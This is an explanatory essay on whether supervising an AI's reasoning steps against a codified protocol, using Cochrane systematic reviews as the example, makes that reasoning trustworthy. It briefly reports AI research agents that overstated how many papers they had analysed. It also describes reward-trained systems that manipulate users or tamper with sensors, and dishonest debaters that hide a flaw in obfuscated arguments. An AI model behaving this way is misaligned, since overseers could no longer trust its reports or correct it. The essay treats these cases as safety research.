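# Does following a codified expert protocol make AI reasoning trustworthy?

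## What are process supervision and codified expert protocols?

Process supervision means training or checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system by judging the steps of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision judges only its final answer or result. A mathematics teacher can likewise mark every line of a calculation or only the answer. Suppose a pupil works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 78, then 340 + 78 = 408. The second line should give 68 and the third should give 418, but the two mistakes cancel out and 408 is the right answer. A teacher who marks only the answer would give full marks and miss both mistakes, which checking each line would reveal.

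Developers often use such marks to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader gives each attempt, or each step of it, a numerical reward. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make highly rewarded attempts or steps more likely.

Ought, a nonprofit that works on using machine learning to support reasoning, places process and outcome supervision at opposite ends of a spectrum. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, is at the outcome end. One of its components looks like a model of the game, but training tuned all the components together for reward, so that component may not represent the game in a way people can interpret. Ought's example of the process end is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its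 modules and deployment plan, not because earlier copies had worked. Many systems fall in between. For example, WebGPT follows a designed sequence of steps to answer questions by searching the web, but it learns what to search for from ratings of its final answers. Ought prefers the process end, largely because on many important questions nobody can check the outcome in time.

Anyone who judges steps needs a standard for what a good step is, and many professions have written theirs down. A codified expert protocol is a written procedure that a profession, such as auditing or surgery, requires or recommends for a type of work. The most relevant one here comes from medicine and governs the systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question by methods stated in advance. The best-known producer of these reviews is Cochrane, a global nonprofit network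 that health researchers founded in 1993. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's manual for reviewers (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the manual's first version dates from May 1994, and the network had 11,000 members in 2023.

### A systematic review, step by step

Ought's example of a good process is a small literature review by someone who wonders whether iron supplements will help or hurt. The person first clarifies the question (what kind of iron, what benefit, what would settle the decision) and then searches for papers. They check whether each study covers a similar question and similar people, whether it is a randomised trial (one that assigns participants to treatments by chance) or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. They exclude any study that fails a check and summarise the rest. If no studies remain,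 they loosen the question and search again. Ought concedes that this is "far from a great process". A full systematic review includes the same steps with many more safeguards, but Cumpston and colleagues note that finishing one often takes more than two years after its plan is published.

Suppose a tired woman of thirty has blood tests that show low iron stores but no anaemia. To ask whether iron would help her, reviewers would specify four elements, known by the acronym PICO: the population (adults with low iron and no anaemia), the intervention (iron), the comparison (a placebo) and the outcomes (such as fatigue and physical fitness). These elements determine which evidence is relevant. Cochrane's *Daily iron supplements reduce iron deficiency anaemia in children and adolescents*, published in November 2026, summarises a review of 114 studies with more than 50,000 participants, but many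 of those studies enrolled children under five, and this patient could learn little from them. A smaller published review does cover adults like her, and the steps that follow use its numbers.

Before collecting any studies, reviewers write down their methods and make the plan public. The iron reviewers registered theirs in PROSPERO, an online register of such plans. (Medical researchers call this plan a "protocol", but "plan" avoids confusion with the profession's general procedure.) They do this early because reviewers usually know some of the literature already. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) warn in *Starting a review* that this knowledge can influence which studies reviewers admit and which outcomes they analyse. A reviewer who remembers that iron trials found less fatigue but no gain in fitness could make fatigue the main outcome, perhaps without noticing. Ought's list has no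 such step, and its last instruction, to loosen the question when nothing survives, lets the search results change the question. Cochrane reviewers can depart from their plans too, but they have to report the differences.

Next, the iron reviewers searched six databases, trial registers, conference proceedings and reference lists, and found 11,580 records. They included only studies in English, which they listed as a limitation. Under Cochrane's standards, as Lasserson and colleagues set them out, reviewers should not restrict a search by language, because a study's findings can affect the language in which researchers publish it.

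Reviewers must then decide which of the 11,580 records to include. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to judge eligibility independently and to decide beforehand how they will settle disagreements. The iron reviewers screened in pairs and ended with 18 trials and 1,170 participants.

How well two screeners agree is harder to measure than it looks, because most records are obviously irrelevant and two careless people would agree on those anyway. Researchers therefore use kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

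kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people might screen the same 1,000 records and each pick 100 as relevant. If 55 of their picks match, they also both reject 855 records, so they agree on 91% of the records. But two people who each picked 100 records at random would be expected to agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 for records both pick, plus 0.9 × 0.9 for records both reject). Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Judged by the percentage alone, the screeners would seem nearly unanimous, even though they shared only 55 of their 100 picks.

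Reviewers extract data from each remaining trial onto a standard form, recording who took part, the dose, how long treatment lasted, and what happened in each group. Two people do this step too. It requires judgement because one trial may report fatigue on several scales. In that case, the iron reviewers' rule was to prefer scores specific to fatigue over general ones.

They also have to decide how far to believe each trial. A risk-of-bias assessment is a structured judgement of whether flaws in a study's design or conduct could distort its result. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes the current Cochrane tool for randomised trials, which covers five areas: how the trial randomised people, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. In each area the assessor answers fairly factual questions with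 "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the assessor may override with reasons. The overall verdict is generally the worst of the five. Measurement is an obvious worry in trials of iron for fatigue, because participants report their own fatigue and may guess what they are taking, since iron tablets can darken the stools.

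The iron reviewers used an older version of the tool. They rated one of the 18 trials at low risk and the other 17 as unclear, mostly because the published reports did not explain how the researchers had randomised participants. Someone following Ought's sketch who discarded every study not clearly at low risk would have lost those 17 trials, including all four behind the review's fatigue result, and would have had to go back and loosen the question. Cochrane instead keeps such trials, and Sterne and colleagues recommend splitting the pooled analysis by risk of bias so readers can see whether the weaker trials account for the result.

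Pooling, or meta-analysis, is the statistical combination of several results into one estimate. In a common form the estimate is a weighted average,

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

where dᵢ is the effect in trial i, sᵢ is its standard error (small when the trial is precise) and τ² is the variation in true effects between trials. Precise trials count for more. The four fatigue trials had used four different questionnaires, so the reviewers divided each trial's difference between groups by the spread of its scores, which puts all four on one scale. The pooled result for 714 participants was −0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.23: people who received iron ended up less tired by a bit over a third of a standard deviation. For maximal oxygen consumption, a laboratory measure of fitness, nine trials with 235 participants gave 0.11, with an interval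 from −0.15 to 0.37. That is compatible with no effect at all.

Finally, the reviewers rate how certain the evidence is for each outcome. Most use a scheme called GRADE, described in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). GRADE has four levels of certainty (high, moderate, low and very low). Reviewers choose a level based on five considerations: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (studies of somewhat different people or treatments), imprecision and publication bias (the tendency of some results to stay unpublished). In the iron review, the reviewers rated the fatigue evidence moderate and the fitness evidence low.

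So iron probably makes people like the thirty-year-old woman somewhat less tired, but there is no good sign that it makes them fitter. However, Dugan, Peeling and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of iron supplementation on physical capacity in non-anaemic iron-deficient individuals*, still called the evidence on treating iron deficiency without anaemia equivocal, and planned a new meta-analysis that would use each participant's data instead of each trial's averages.

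### Manuals, checklists and appraisal tools

Several documents govern this work, and people often cite one as if it did the job of another.

| Kind of document | Example | Who uses it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct manual | Cochrane Handbook | Reviewers, while planning and doing the review |
| Reporting checklist | PRISMA | Reviewers, while writing it up |
| Tool for judging studies | RoB 2 | Reviewers, on results from the trials they include |
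| Tool for judging reviews | AMSTAR 2, ROBIS | Readers and researchers, on a finished review |

The conduct manual is the Cochrane Handbook (Cochrane, 2024), whose core chapters roughly follow the order of the work, from starting a review to interpreting the results. It includes numbered standards alongside its explanations, and each standard is either mandatory or "highly desirable". Cochrane's *Performing the review (C24-C75)* lists 52 standards for the stages from search to summary. Editors can refuse a review whose authors skip a mandatory standard without justification.

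PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a checklist of what a review should report. It does not certify that anyone did the work well. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cochrane separates reporting from conduct because "good reporting cannot improve poor conduct", and poor reporting can hide good conduct as easily as bad. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), a 16-item extension for reporting literature searches, states that it is meant to guide reporting only. Its first item is to name every database searched and the platform used. A team that searched one badly chosen database can fully satisfy that item by naming the database and its platform. A careful reader will then spot the weakness, as the checklist intends, but a tick beside the item does not reveal it.

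Assessors use RoB 2 to judge the risk of bias in a single result from a single trial, so the same trial can get a low-risk rating for a blood test and a worse rating for self-reported fatigue. RoB 2 does not assess the review that includes the trial.

To assess how well a systematic review was done, researchers use AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS. AMSTAR 2 has 16 questions about how the reviewers worked, such as whether they fixed their methods in advance and whether two people selected the studies. Seven of the questions are critical. Failing one of these normally lowers the assessor's overall confidence in the review to "low", and failing two or more lowers it to "critically low". With ROBIS (Risk Of Bias In Systematic reviews), the assessor examines four areas (eligibility criteria, finding and selecting studies, data collection and appraisal, and synthesis) and then judges whether the review's conclusions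 are at risk of bias. Both tools depend on what the reviewers reported, which is one reason reporting matters even though it can't fix a poorly done review.

### What "trustworthy" can mean

Lasserson and colleagues write that reviews must be "correct, and be seen to be correct". It helps to separate four properties of a review. First, its conclusion may be correct, meaning that iron, for example, does reduce fatigue in such patients by about the stated amount. Second, others may be able to reach the same conclusion. It is reproducible if they reach it by analysing the same data again in the same way, and replicable if they get a similar answer by repeating the whole review, including the search. Third, the conclusion may be free of the author's interests, which is why Cochrane refuses funding for a review from companies with a stake in the outcome. Fourth, the review's steps may be open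 to inspection, so that an outsider can see what the reviewers did and where they could have gone wrong.

These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose many participants in all four fatigue trials guessed that they were receiving iron and felt better for that reason. Every competent team would pool the same trials and get −0.38, with no money at stake and every step on record, and all of them would overstate the benefit. Conversely, a scientist paid by a supplement maker may be right about iron, and so may an experienced doctor who cannot explain their hunch. An AI system's answers can also have some of these properties without the others. Checking final answers tests whether they are correct, if someone knows the correct answer, but shows little about how the system reached them. Checking steps requires steps that a supervisor can inspect, and whether good-looking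 steps also lead to correct answers is an empirical question.

Inspection can be useful even when nobody doubts the conclusion. *Iron deficiency without anemia*, a clinical article from August 2026, cites the fatigue estimate of −0.38 as a finding about oral iron from 18 trials with 1,170 participants. Because the reviewers listed which trials went into each calculation, anyone can check that the estimate came from four trials with 714 participants, and that two of the four used intravenous iron.

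## Why might following a protocol make AI reasoning trustworthy?

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) makes the fullest case for supervising an AI system's steps. It argues that people can judge steps even when the outcome will arrive late or never, and that a system that gets no reward for outcomes has no reason to game the way outcomes are measured. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun worked at Ought and later co-founded Elicit, which sells AI tools for research.

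### Late outcomes and gamed measures

Training on outcomes requires many attempts with known results. For the tasks Stuhlmüller and Byun care about most, such as forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines or making AI policy, known results are scarce and each new one may take decades. Results come much faster for tasks like persuading someone in a short conversation or keeping them watching videos. Developers who can train only on outcomes will therefore tend to make AI better at persuasion than at policy. Supervising the reasoning steps could correct this, because a person can judge today whether a forecast uses sensible evidence.

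People already trust some conclusions they can't check directly because they trust each step of the reasoning. For example, nobody today can observe when the first stone tools were made, but archaeologists can estimate their age from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the polarity of the earth's magnetic field at the time.

Literature searches raise a similar problem, as Stuhlmüller explained in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If a system reports that a published paper refutes a claim, it can produce the paper for a person to read. But if it reports that no such paper exists, the only evidence is the search, which has to be one that would have found the paper if it existed. Every systematic review depends on a negative answer of this kind, because its authors imply that they have not missed any trials that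 matter.

Developers often can't measure what they want, so they measure something that usually goes along with it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of using people's reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard to get high ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving them. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this to get worse as systems become more capable, because a very capable system could also raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If the score doesn't depend on how things turn out, such tampering doesn't raise it.

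But the grades given to steps are also a measure, so a system may learn to write steps that only look good. How much safety process supervision adds therefore depends on how well graders can tell these from good steps, which is easier when steps are short and each makes sense alone.

### Breaking a task into parts

Ought calls splitting up thinking in this way factored cognition. Its example of a literature review suits this approach. Whether iron helps tired people is a hard question, but someone can answer "did this trial randomise its participants?" in a few minutes, and a grader can mark the answer without knowing anything about iron. A developer can collect people's answers to thousands of such small questions, train a model on each type of question, and chain the models together. To answer a question from the web, for instance, one model might turn the question into search queries,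 another might pick out relevant extracts, and another might shorten a long answer.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also compare ways to build an adviser for business decisions. A developer could train it on financial returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who would use AI tools to examine each option thoroughly. A compromise would use the supervisor's judgement to draw up a shortlist and an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose from it.

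They claim little originality and give most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Christiano developed his version, iterated amplification, with Shlegeris and Amodei. A person receives a question too hard to answer alone, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. At first the model's replies are random and the person does all the work, so the model learns only the answers a person can give unaided. Once it has learned those, the person can rely on it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Nobody needs to know the right answer to the hard question in advance, because the only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers.

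Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same reshuffle, a question that someone can split into two questions about half as many reshuffles. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a fixed algorithm replaced the person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

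Iterated amplification also differs from following a protocol in that it uses decomposition only to produce training data, and the finished model may solve the problem by a completely different method. For example, a model that has learned to imitate the results of good systematic reviews isn't necessarily carrying out a review. Christiano and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage, since solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. Stuhlmüller and Byun want the finished system to keep the parts so that people can inspect them.

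### Why outcome training tends to win

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. A developer can start with a sensible set of parts, measure the quality of the final answer, and adjust all the parts together to improve it. As the score rises, the parts gradually stop doing the jobs their designer gave them. The component that writes search queries might produce strings that mean nothing to a reader but help the next component. Computer vision and language processing both moved to end-to-end training, and the older structured systems in those fields are now far behind.

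They hoped process-based systems might resist this pressure. One part of the system would review proposed changes and reject any that raised the score by making another part's role unclear. A commenter on the essay asked why anyone running such a system would include that rule, given the pressure to improve results. The same commenter suggested a more commercial reason to keep parts separate, which is that a developer can train a general vision component once and reuse it in many robots. Another commenter doubted that a complicated process is easier to predict than a system trained for a known outcome, and thought people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome well.

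By January 2025, outcome training had produced DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning. In Elicit's *Against RL*, written that month, Stuhlmüller predicted that reinforcement learning would succeed before it failed. He still thought it was the wrong basis for very capable systems because it teaches them little from each example, encourages them to game their rewards, and makes their reasoning harder to read. An early version of R1, for example, mixed several languages in its written reasoning. In the 2026 interview, he joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they first favoured process supervision, though he thought the justification had held up. He called the choice between checking outputs and checking process "still open".

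### Can people split problems up well enough?

Another objection is that decomposition fails even when nobody is optimising against it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (August 2022), which he presented as deliberately one-sided. His main evidence comes from ordinary work. A lawyer knows how to write contracts and a business owner knows what the business needs, yet Wentworth would expect the two together to write a worse contract than one owner who also knew the law, because even with good intentions, people fail to pass on much of what they know. He accepts that some work divides well, such as production line work, but a plan to make AI safe by decomposition needs nearly every problem to divide well, including all the subproblems.

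He also pointed to an experiment Ought ran in late 2018, in which programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each person had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a stranger took over. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Some spent their whole ten minutes reading what others had written. Ought drew only a weak conclusion, because the volunteers were inexperienced and it had not properly compared them with people working alone.

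Other researchers replied that groups of AI systems would differ from groups of people because copies of one model have no rival careers or departments. They added that once someone has designed a good way to divide the work, every copy can use it without extra teaching, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Wentworth found this last point persuasive, but thought its supporters should already be testing such procedures on people.

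This dispute matters less for codified protocols than for decomposition in general. The relay players had to work out how to divide each puzzle under time pressure, whereas systematic reviewers use a division of labour that their profession has refined for decades. One person can judge whether a trial is eligible without having read the other 11,000 records. So Wentworth's objection mostly limits how far the approach can be extended to other tasks. Within a review, it applies more strongly to steps that require considering the review as a whole, such as choosing the question or interpreting conflicting trials.

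Decomposition can also hide a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in debate, a form of supervision in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One debater supports its answer by splitting it into smaller claims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to assess. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that its opponent can determine that one must be false but not which one. Such obfuscated arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments. A supervisor who checks steps one by one could approve them all, including the false one.

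Their proposed remedy changes the opponent's job. Instead of finding the false claim, the opponent gives each claim a probability of being true, and the first debater must then show that one of those probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the first debater can't show that the low probabilities are unreasonable, and so loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest opponent can win on average without much more computation than the dishonest debater uses. The cost is that some correct arguments lose too. To be sure of winning, an honest debater needs an argument that is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. (An early version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

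### Elicit's claim about PRISMA

Elicit now sells a version of Ought's idea. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, says the company tries to make hard-to-verify tasks easy to verify. One way is to have its software write explicit "research programs", which generalise the systematic review and make it easier to check how the software reached an answer.

In May 2026 Elicit announced that its systematic-review product supports PRISMA 2020, and argued that general-purpose chatbots are unusable for such reviews because they don't follow a standard process. The company wrote that PRISMA is "a property of the process that produced it", not something to attach to a finished output. Elicit sells the product, so it has an obvious interest in this claim.

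The claim is partly right, because reviewers can't honestly report how many records they excluded, and why, unless they kept track as they worked. But Elicit treats PRISMA, a reporting checklist, as a standard for how to conduct a review. For example, it says in its announcement that PRISMA calls for two reviewers for every paper, when under PRISMA authors only have to report how many people screened each record.

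The way the product works supports Elicit's argument better. As Stuhlmüller and Byun described it to The Cognitive Revolution, the AI agent writes a short program with commands such as "screen all these papers" or "extract data from all these papers", and ordinary software then runs it. Byun's selling point is that document 9,999 goes through the same process as document 5. That gives good assurance that the software screened each paper, but not that it judged each one correctly. Elicit has to rely on accuracy tests for that.

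Following the process can also conflict with getting the best result. Elicit considers keyword searches completely reproducible but brittle. A semantic search, which looks for papers with a similar meaning, can be more comprehensive but is harder to document and repeat. Elicit therefore offers both.

### Five conditions

A protocol gives people good reason to trust an AI system's answer only if all of the following are true.

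1. The protocol is sound and complete. It is sound if its steps, when someone does them properly, lead to correct conclusions, and complete if it includes every step that the conclusion needs. Ought's sketch of a literature review, which has no plan fixed in advance, is incomplete.
2. The system really carries out the steps. Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which his team asked several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. When the team then asked how many papers they had analysed, the typical reply was an apology for not having done all 100. He put this down to training that rewards outputs, since a user who read only the finished analysis would not have noticed.
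3. The instructions lead different users to the same judgements. Two assessors might read the same trial, follow the RoB 2 guidance carefully, and answer "probably yes" and "probably no" to the same question. In that case the verdict depends on who did the assessment.
4. The inputs are honest. If researchers invented the patients in some of the iron trials, a reviewer could pool the results perfectly and still get a wrong answer.
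5. The supervisor can see what the system did. Stuhlmüller was unsure how far to trust a model's written reasoning, but thought its tool calls (recorded actions such as opening a file) were more informative. If the log shows that a model never opened a paper's methods section, its verdict on the methods has no basis. The log can't show whether the model understood a section that it did open.

### How small errors add up

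Each of these conditions might hold most of the time, but a protocol with many steps needs more than that. If a conclusion depends on n steps, and each step independently goes right with probability p, the chance that all of them go right is

P = pⁿ

If each of ten steps is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step it is about 90%, and reaching 95% overall would take about 99.5% per step. Few graders could tell a 95% reliable step from a 99% reliable one, yet about four runs in ten would contain an error at the lower rate, compared with one in ten at the higher. A long chain like this has the sensitivity that worries Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

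The formula assumes that every step is essential, but many steps in a systematic review aren't. Leaving out one small trial out of eighteen would usually change the pooled result only slightly, whereas misunderstanding the question at the start could spoil everything after it. Mistakes can also cancel out, as they did in the pupil's multiplication. So 60% is the chance of a run without errors, but the chance of a correct answer may be higher.

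It also assumes that errors are independent. If the same runs tend to go wrong at several steps, perhaps because some papers are badly written, more runs will be free of errors. With ten steps that are each 95% accurate, the share of error-free runs could range from 50%, if no run ever contained more than one error, to 95%, if all ten errors always occurred together.

Shared errors do more harm when a second person or system is supposed to catch them. Suppose each of two screeners misses ten of 100 relevant studies, and the team keeps any study that either of them picks. If their misses are independent, the pair will lose only about one study. But if both overlook the same five because the abstracts are misleading, they will lose at least five. Two runs of the same AI model are likely to share many blind spots, which makes them worse at checking each other than independent screeners would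 be.

Good checking can make up for a lot of unreliability. If a checker catches and corrects four out of five errors at every step of a ten-step protocol, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of an error-free run rises from about 60% to about 90%. A single check at the end can do nearly as well. If it rejects four out of five faulty runs and no good ones, about 88% of the runs that pass will be free of errors, though the team will have to redo or discard about a third of all runs.

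Checking reasoning only at the end requires something to check it against, and the argument for process supervision began with tasks where the outcome is unavailable. Partial checks may still be possible. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that retracing every step of a long piece of reasoning is inefficient, and suggested testing whether conclusions contradict each other and how much they change when the inputs change. For example, the iron reviewers could remove one trial at a time and see whether their result of −0.38 changed much.

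A failed check at the end also doesn't show where the mistake is. In Ought's relay, players could find out at once from the puzzle website whether an answer was right. A chain of 41 people still failed to solve one puzzle, probably because of a bug in a single line of code that nobody found in ten minutes.

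## Do reviewers who say they follow a protocol follow it?

When Stuhlmüller's team questioned its AI research agents, the agents typically apologised for not having analysed all 100 papers. Researchers can't question every systematic reviewer this way, but they can compare what reviewers say they did with what they published. Such comparisons are part of meta-research, the study of how researchers work and how reliable their results are, and many use the PRISMA checklist.

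### Audits against PRISMA

Nawijn, Ham and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of reporting of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in emergency medicine*, scored 112 reviews that five leading emergency medicine journals published in 2015 and 2016. The average review adequately covered 18 of PRISMA's 27 items, and no review covered them all. Every review gave a rationale, but only 19% said whether a plan existed or where to find it. Most included a flow diagram of how they selected studies, yet only 26% gave the reasons for exclusions at each stage. The scoring was strict, since methods items generally earned credit only if they appeared under the heading "methods". (Nawijn and colleagues did not register a plan for their own audit either.)

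Sixty-seven of the reviews mentioned following PRISMA. They averaged 18.6 items, against 17.8 for the other 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The sample is small enough that a real difference of about two items is still possible. The difference was clearer between journals, with an average of 19.2 items in the three that required PRISMA and 17.2 in the two that did not. This suggests that requiring PRISMA works better than relying on reviewers to say they follow it. However, the comparison covers only five journals, and the three that required PRISMA were also cited more often, so they may attract more careful authors.

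A newer audit in the same field offers slightly more support for claims of adherence. In *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) examined 131 reviews from 2021 to 2023. Reviews that used the updated PRISMA 2020 covered 72.8% of its items, compared with 68.4% for the rest, and again none covered everything. The odds ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval was calculated as if each item were a separate observation, and a careless team will tend to miss several items in the same review. Of the 100 reviews in the comparison group, 78 had used the 2009 version of PRISMA, so this is mostly a test of the new checklist against the old one.

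*Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022) has the broadest sample, with 300 reviews drawn at random from those that five databases added in late 2020. The reviews covered health, social, behavioural and educational interventions. The study found no evidence that authors who said they used a reporting guideline reported more completely than those who didn't. Only 38% of the reviews cited a registration record, and 71% gave a full search strategy for at least one database. Journal rules again seemed to matter. Authors shared data or other materials in 2% of reviews in journals without a data-sharing rule, and in 18% of reviews in journals that required either data sharing or a statement about data availability. Many who shared nothing under such a rule could still have complied by stating that the data were unavailable.

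Average scores are similar in other fields. *Reporting Quality of Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2025 audit of research on football injuries, reports an average of 70.4%. *Reporting quality of systematic reviews published from 2011 to 2024*, a 2026 audit of 20 reviews in a Korean nursing journal, reports 64.7%. The nursing audit applied the 2020 checklist to reviews from as early as 2011, so some of the reviewers could not have followed it.

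Claims to follow a protocol may mean so little partly because hardly anyone checks them. Uttley and Montgomery (2017), in *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, pointed out that journal editors and peer reviewers are unlikely to have time. Strawbridge, Sharma and colleagues (2025), writing as journal editors in *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, describe a "tick-box" approach to PRISMA and registration. They see manuscripts that claim to follow PRISMA but omit the search terms. They also often see one person doing work that needs two, sometimes with a colleague checking a sample of perhaps 10%. In their experience, many of these projects are unfunded, and the teams lack anyone with enough expertise to supervise.

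Many authors also misunderstand what PRISMA is for. Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews*, read every sentence about the use of PRISMA 2020 in 200 reviews that cite it. In 55.5% of the reviews, the described use was outside its purpose, typically as a guide to conducting the review. Only 20.5% clearly described using it for reporting, and the rest were ambiguous. Some of this may be loose wording by people who also had a proper manual. But someone who actually plans a search from PRISMA gets no advice on which databases to choose. Elicit's announcement made the same mistake, and an AI model that learns from published reviews will encounter the wrong description more often than the right one.

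### Are the appraisal tools too harsh?

PRISMA audits measure what reviewers reported. AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS come closer to measuring how well reviewers did the work, and the results look worse. In a comparison of the two tools, 27 trained volunteers applied both to 200 systematic reviews. They rated 73% of the reviews low or critically low with AMSTAR 2, and 81% at high risk of bias with ROBIS. Cochrane reviews did far better. With ROBIS, the volunteers rated 37 of the 68 Cochrane reviews at low risk of bias, but only one of the other 132. The researchers deliberately included many Cochrane reviews, so a random sample would probably have scored worse overall.

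Four in five reviews used methods that left room for error, but their conclusions may still be right. It can also be unfair to apply these tools to older reviews or to other kinds of review. In this sample, 85% of the reviews came out before 2018, when few people used AMSTAR 2. About a quarter covered topics such as how common a disease is, whereas AMSTAR 2 is for reviews of treatments.

AMSTAR 2's scoring rules also make its ratings more severe. Suppose the iron reviewers had done every step well but forgotten to mention their registered plan and to list the studies they rejected after reading them in full. Both omissions count as critical in AMSTAR 2, so the review would rate "critically low", although its fatigue estimate would still be −0.38. To fully meet the item on rejected studies, reviewers must also justify the exclusions. In *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses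 of Melanoma Therapies*, only 7.5% of 200 reviews did so, though most of the others partly met the item, and 58.5% of the 200 rated critically low overall. The ratings were not significantly associated with spin, which means presenting results more favourably than the evidence justifies. Readers may therefore learn little from an AMSTAR 2 rating about whether an abstract exaggerates.

Poor reporting also makes it hard to tell a skipped step from an unmentioned one. In the 200-review comparison, most reviews left out so much that a full assessment was impossible. Some omissions also matter in themselves. Without a public plan, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers changed the question after seeing the results. Among reviews with a meta-analysis, assessors found a plan fixed in advance for every Cochrane review but for only about 14% of the others. AI systems should have an advantage here,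 because software can log each step automatically and a supervisor need not rely on the system's own account.

### Departures from the plan

When a plan is public, researchers can compare it with the finished review. In an early comparison published in 2002, Silagy and colleagues found a major change in 43 of 47 Cochrane reviews, according to Uttley and Montgomery. A major change can be a sensible correction, so that number alone is weak evidence of bias.

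Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with their plans and found that the outcomes differed in 64 (22%). In 48 of these, the reviewers had changed a primary outcome, one of the results they treated as most important, for example by dropping it or by promoting a secondary outcome. Kirkham and colleagues asked these reviewers why. Twenty-eight could give a reason, and eight of these had made the change after reading the trial results. Others had acted on advice from editors or peer reviewers, or had recognised an outcome's importance before they saw any results.

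Suspect changes to primary outcomes therefore affected at least 3% of the 288 reviews. The share would be about 10% if all 20 authors who did not reply or could not remember had also changed their outcomes after seeing the results. Readers had almost no way of spotting these changes, because only four of the 64 reviews with a discrepancy explained it, and none of the eight suspect reviews did.

The changes also tended to favour positive findings. Among new or promoted outcomes, 14 of 26 meta-analyses (54%) gave a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, compared with 67 of 206 (33%) for unchanged outcomes, a ratio of 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). Some of this difference may have an innocent explanation. A team that promotes an outcome only because more trials measured it will also have more data, and so a better chance of a significant result. Kirkham and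 colleagues say reviewers should not change outcomes for that reason either.

They also saw improvement over time. Earlier studies had found discrepancies in 81% of Cochrane reviews from 2000 and 47% of those from 2005 and 2006. A further drop to 22% within about a year is suspiciously fast, and the studies probably counted discrepancies differently. Discrepancies were harder to measure outside Cochrane, because only 11% of other treatment reviews from 2004 mentioned a plan.

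### Using RoB 2 against its own guidance

A team can also name the right tool but use it wrongly. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2022) checked whether 208 reviews that claimed to use RoB 2 had judged each primary outcome separately, as the tool's guidance requires.

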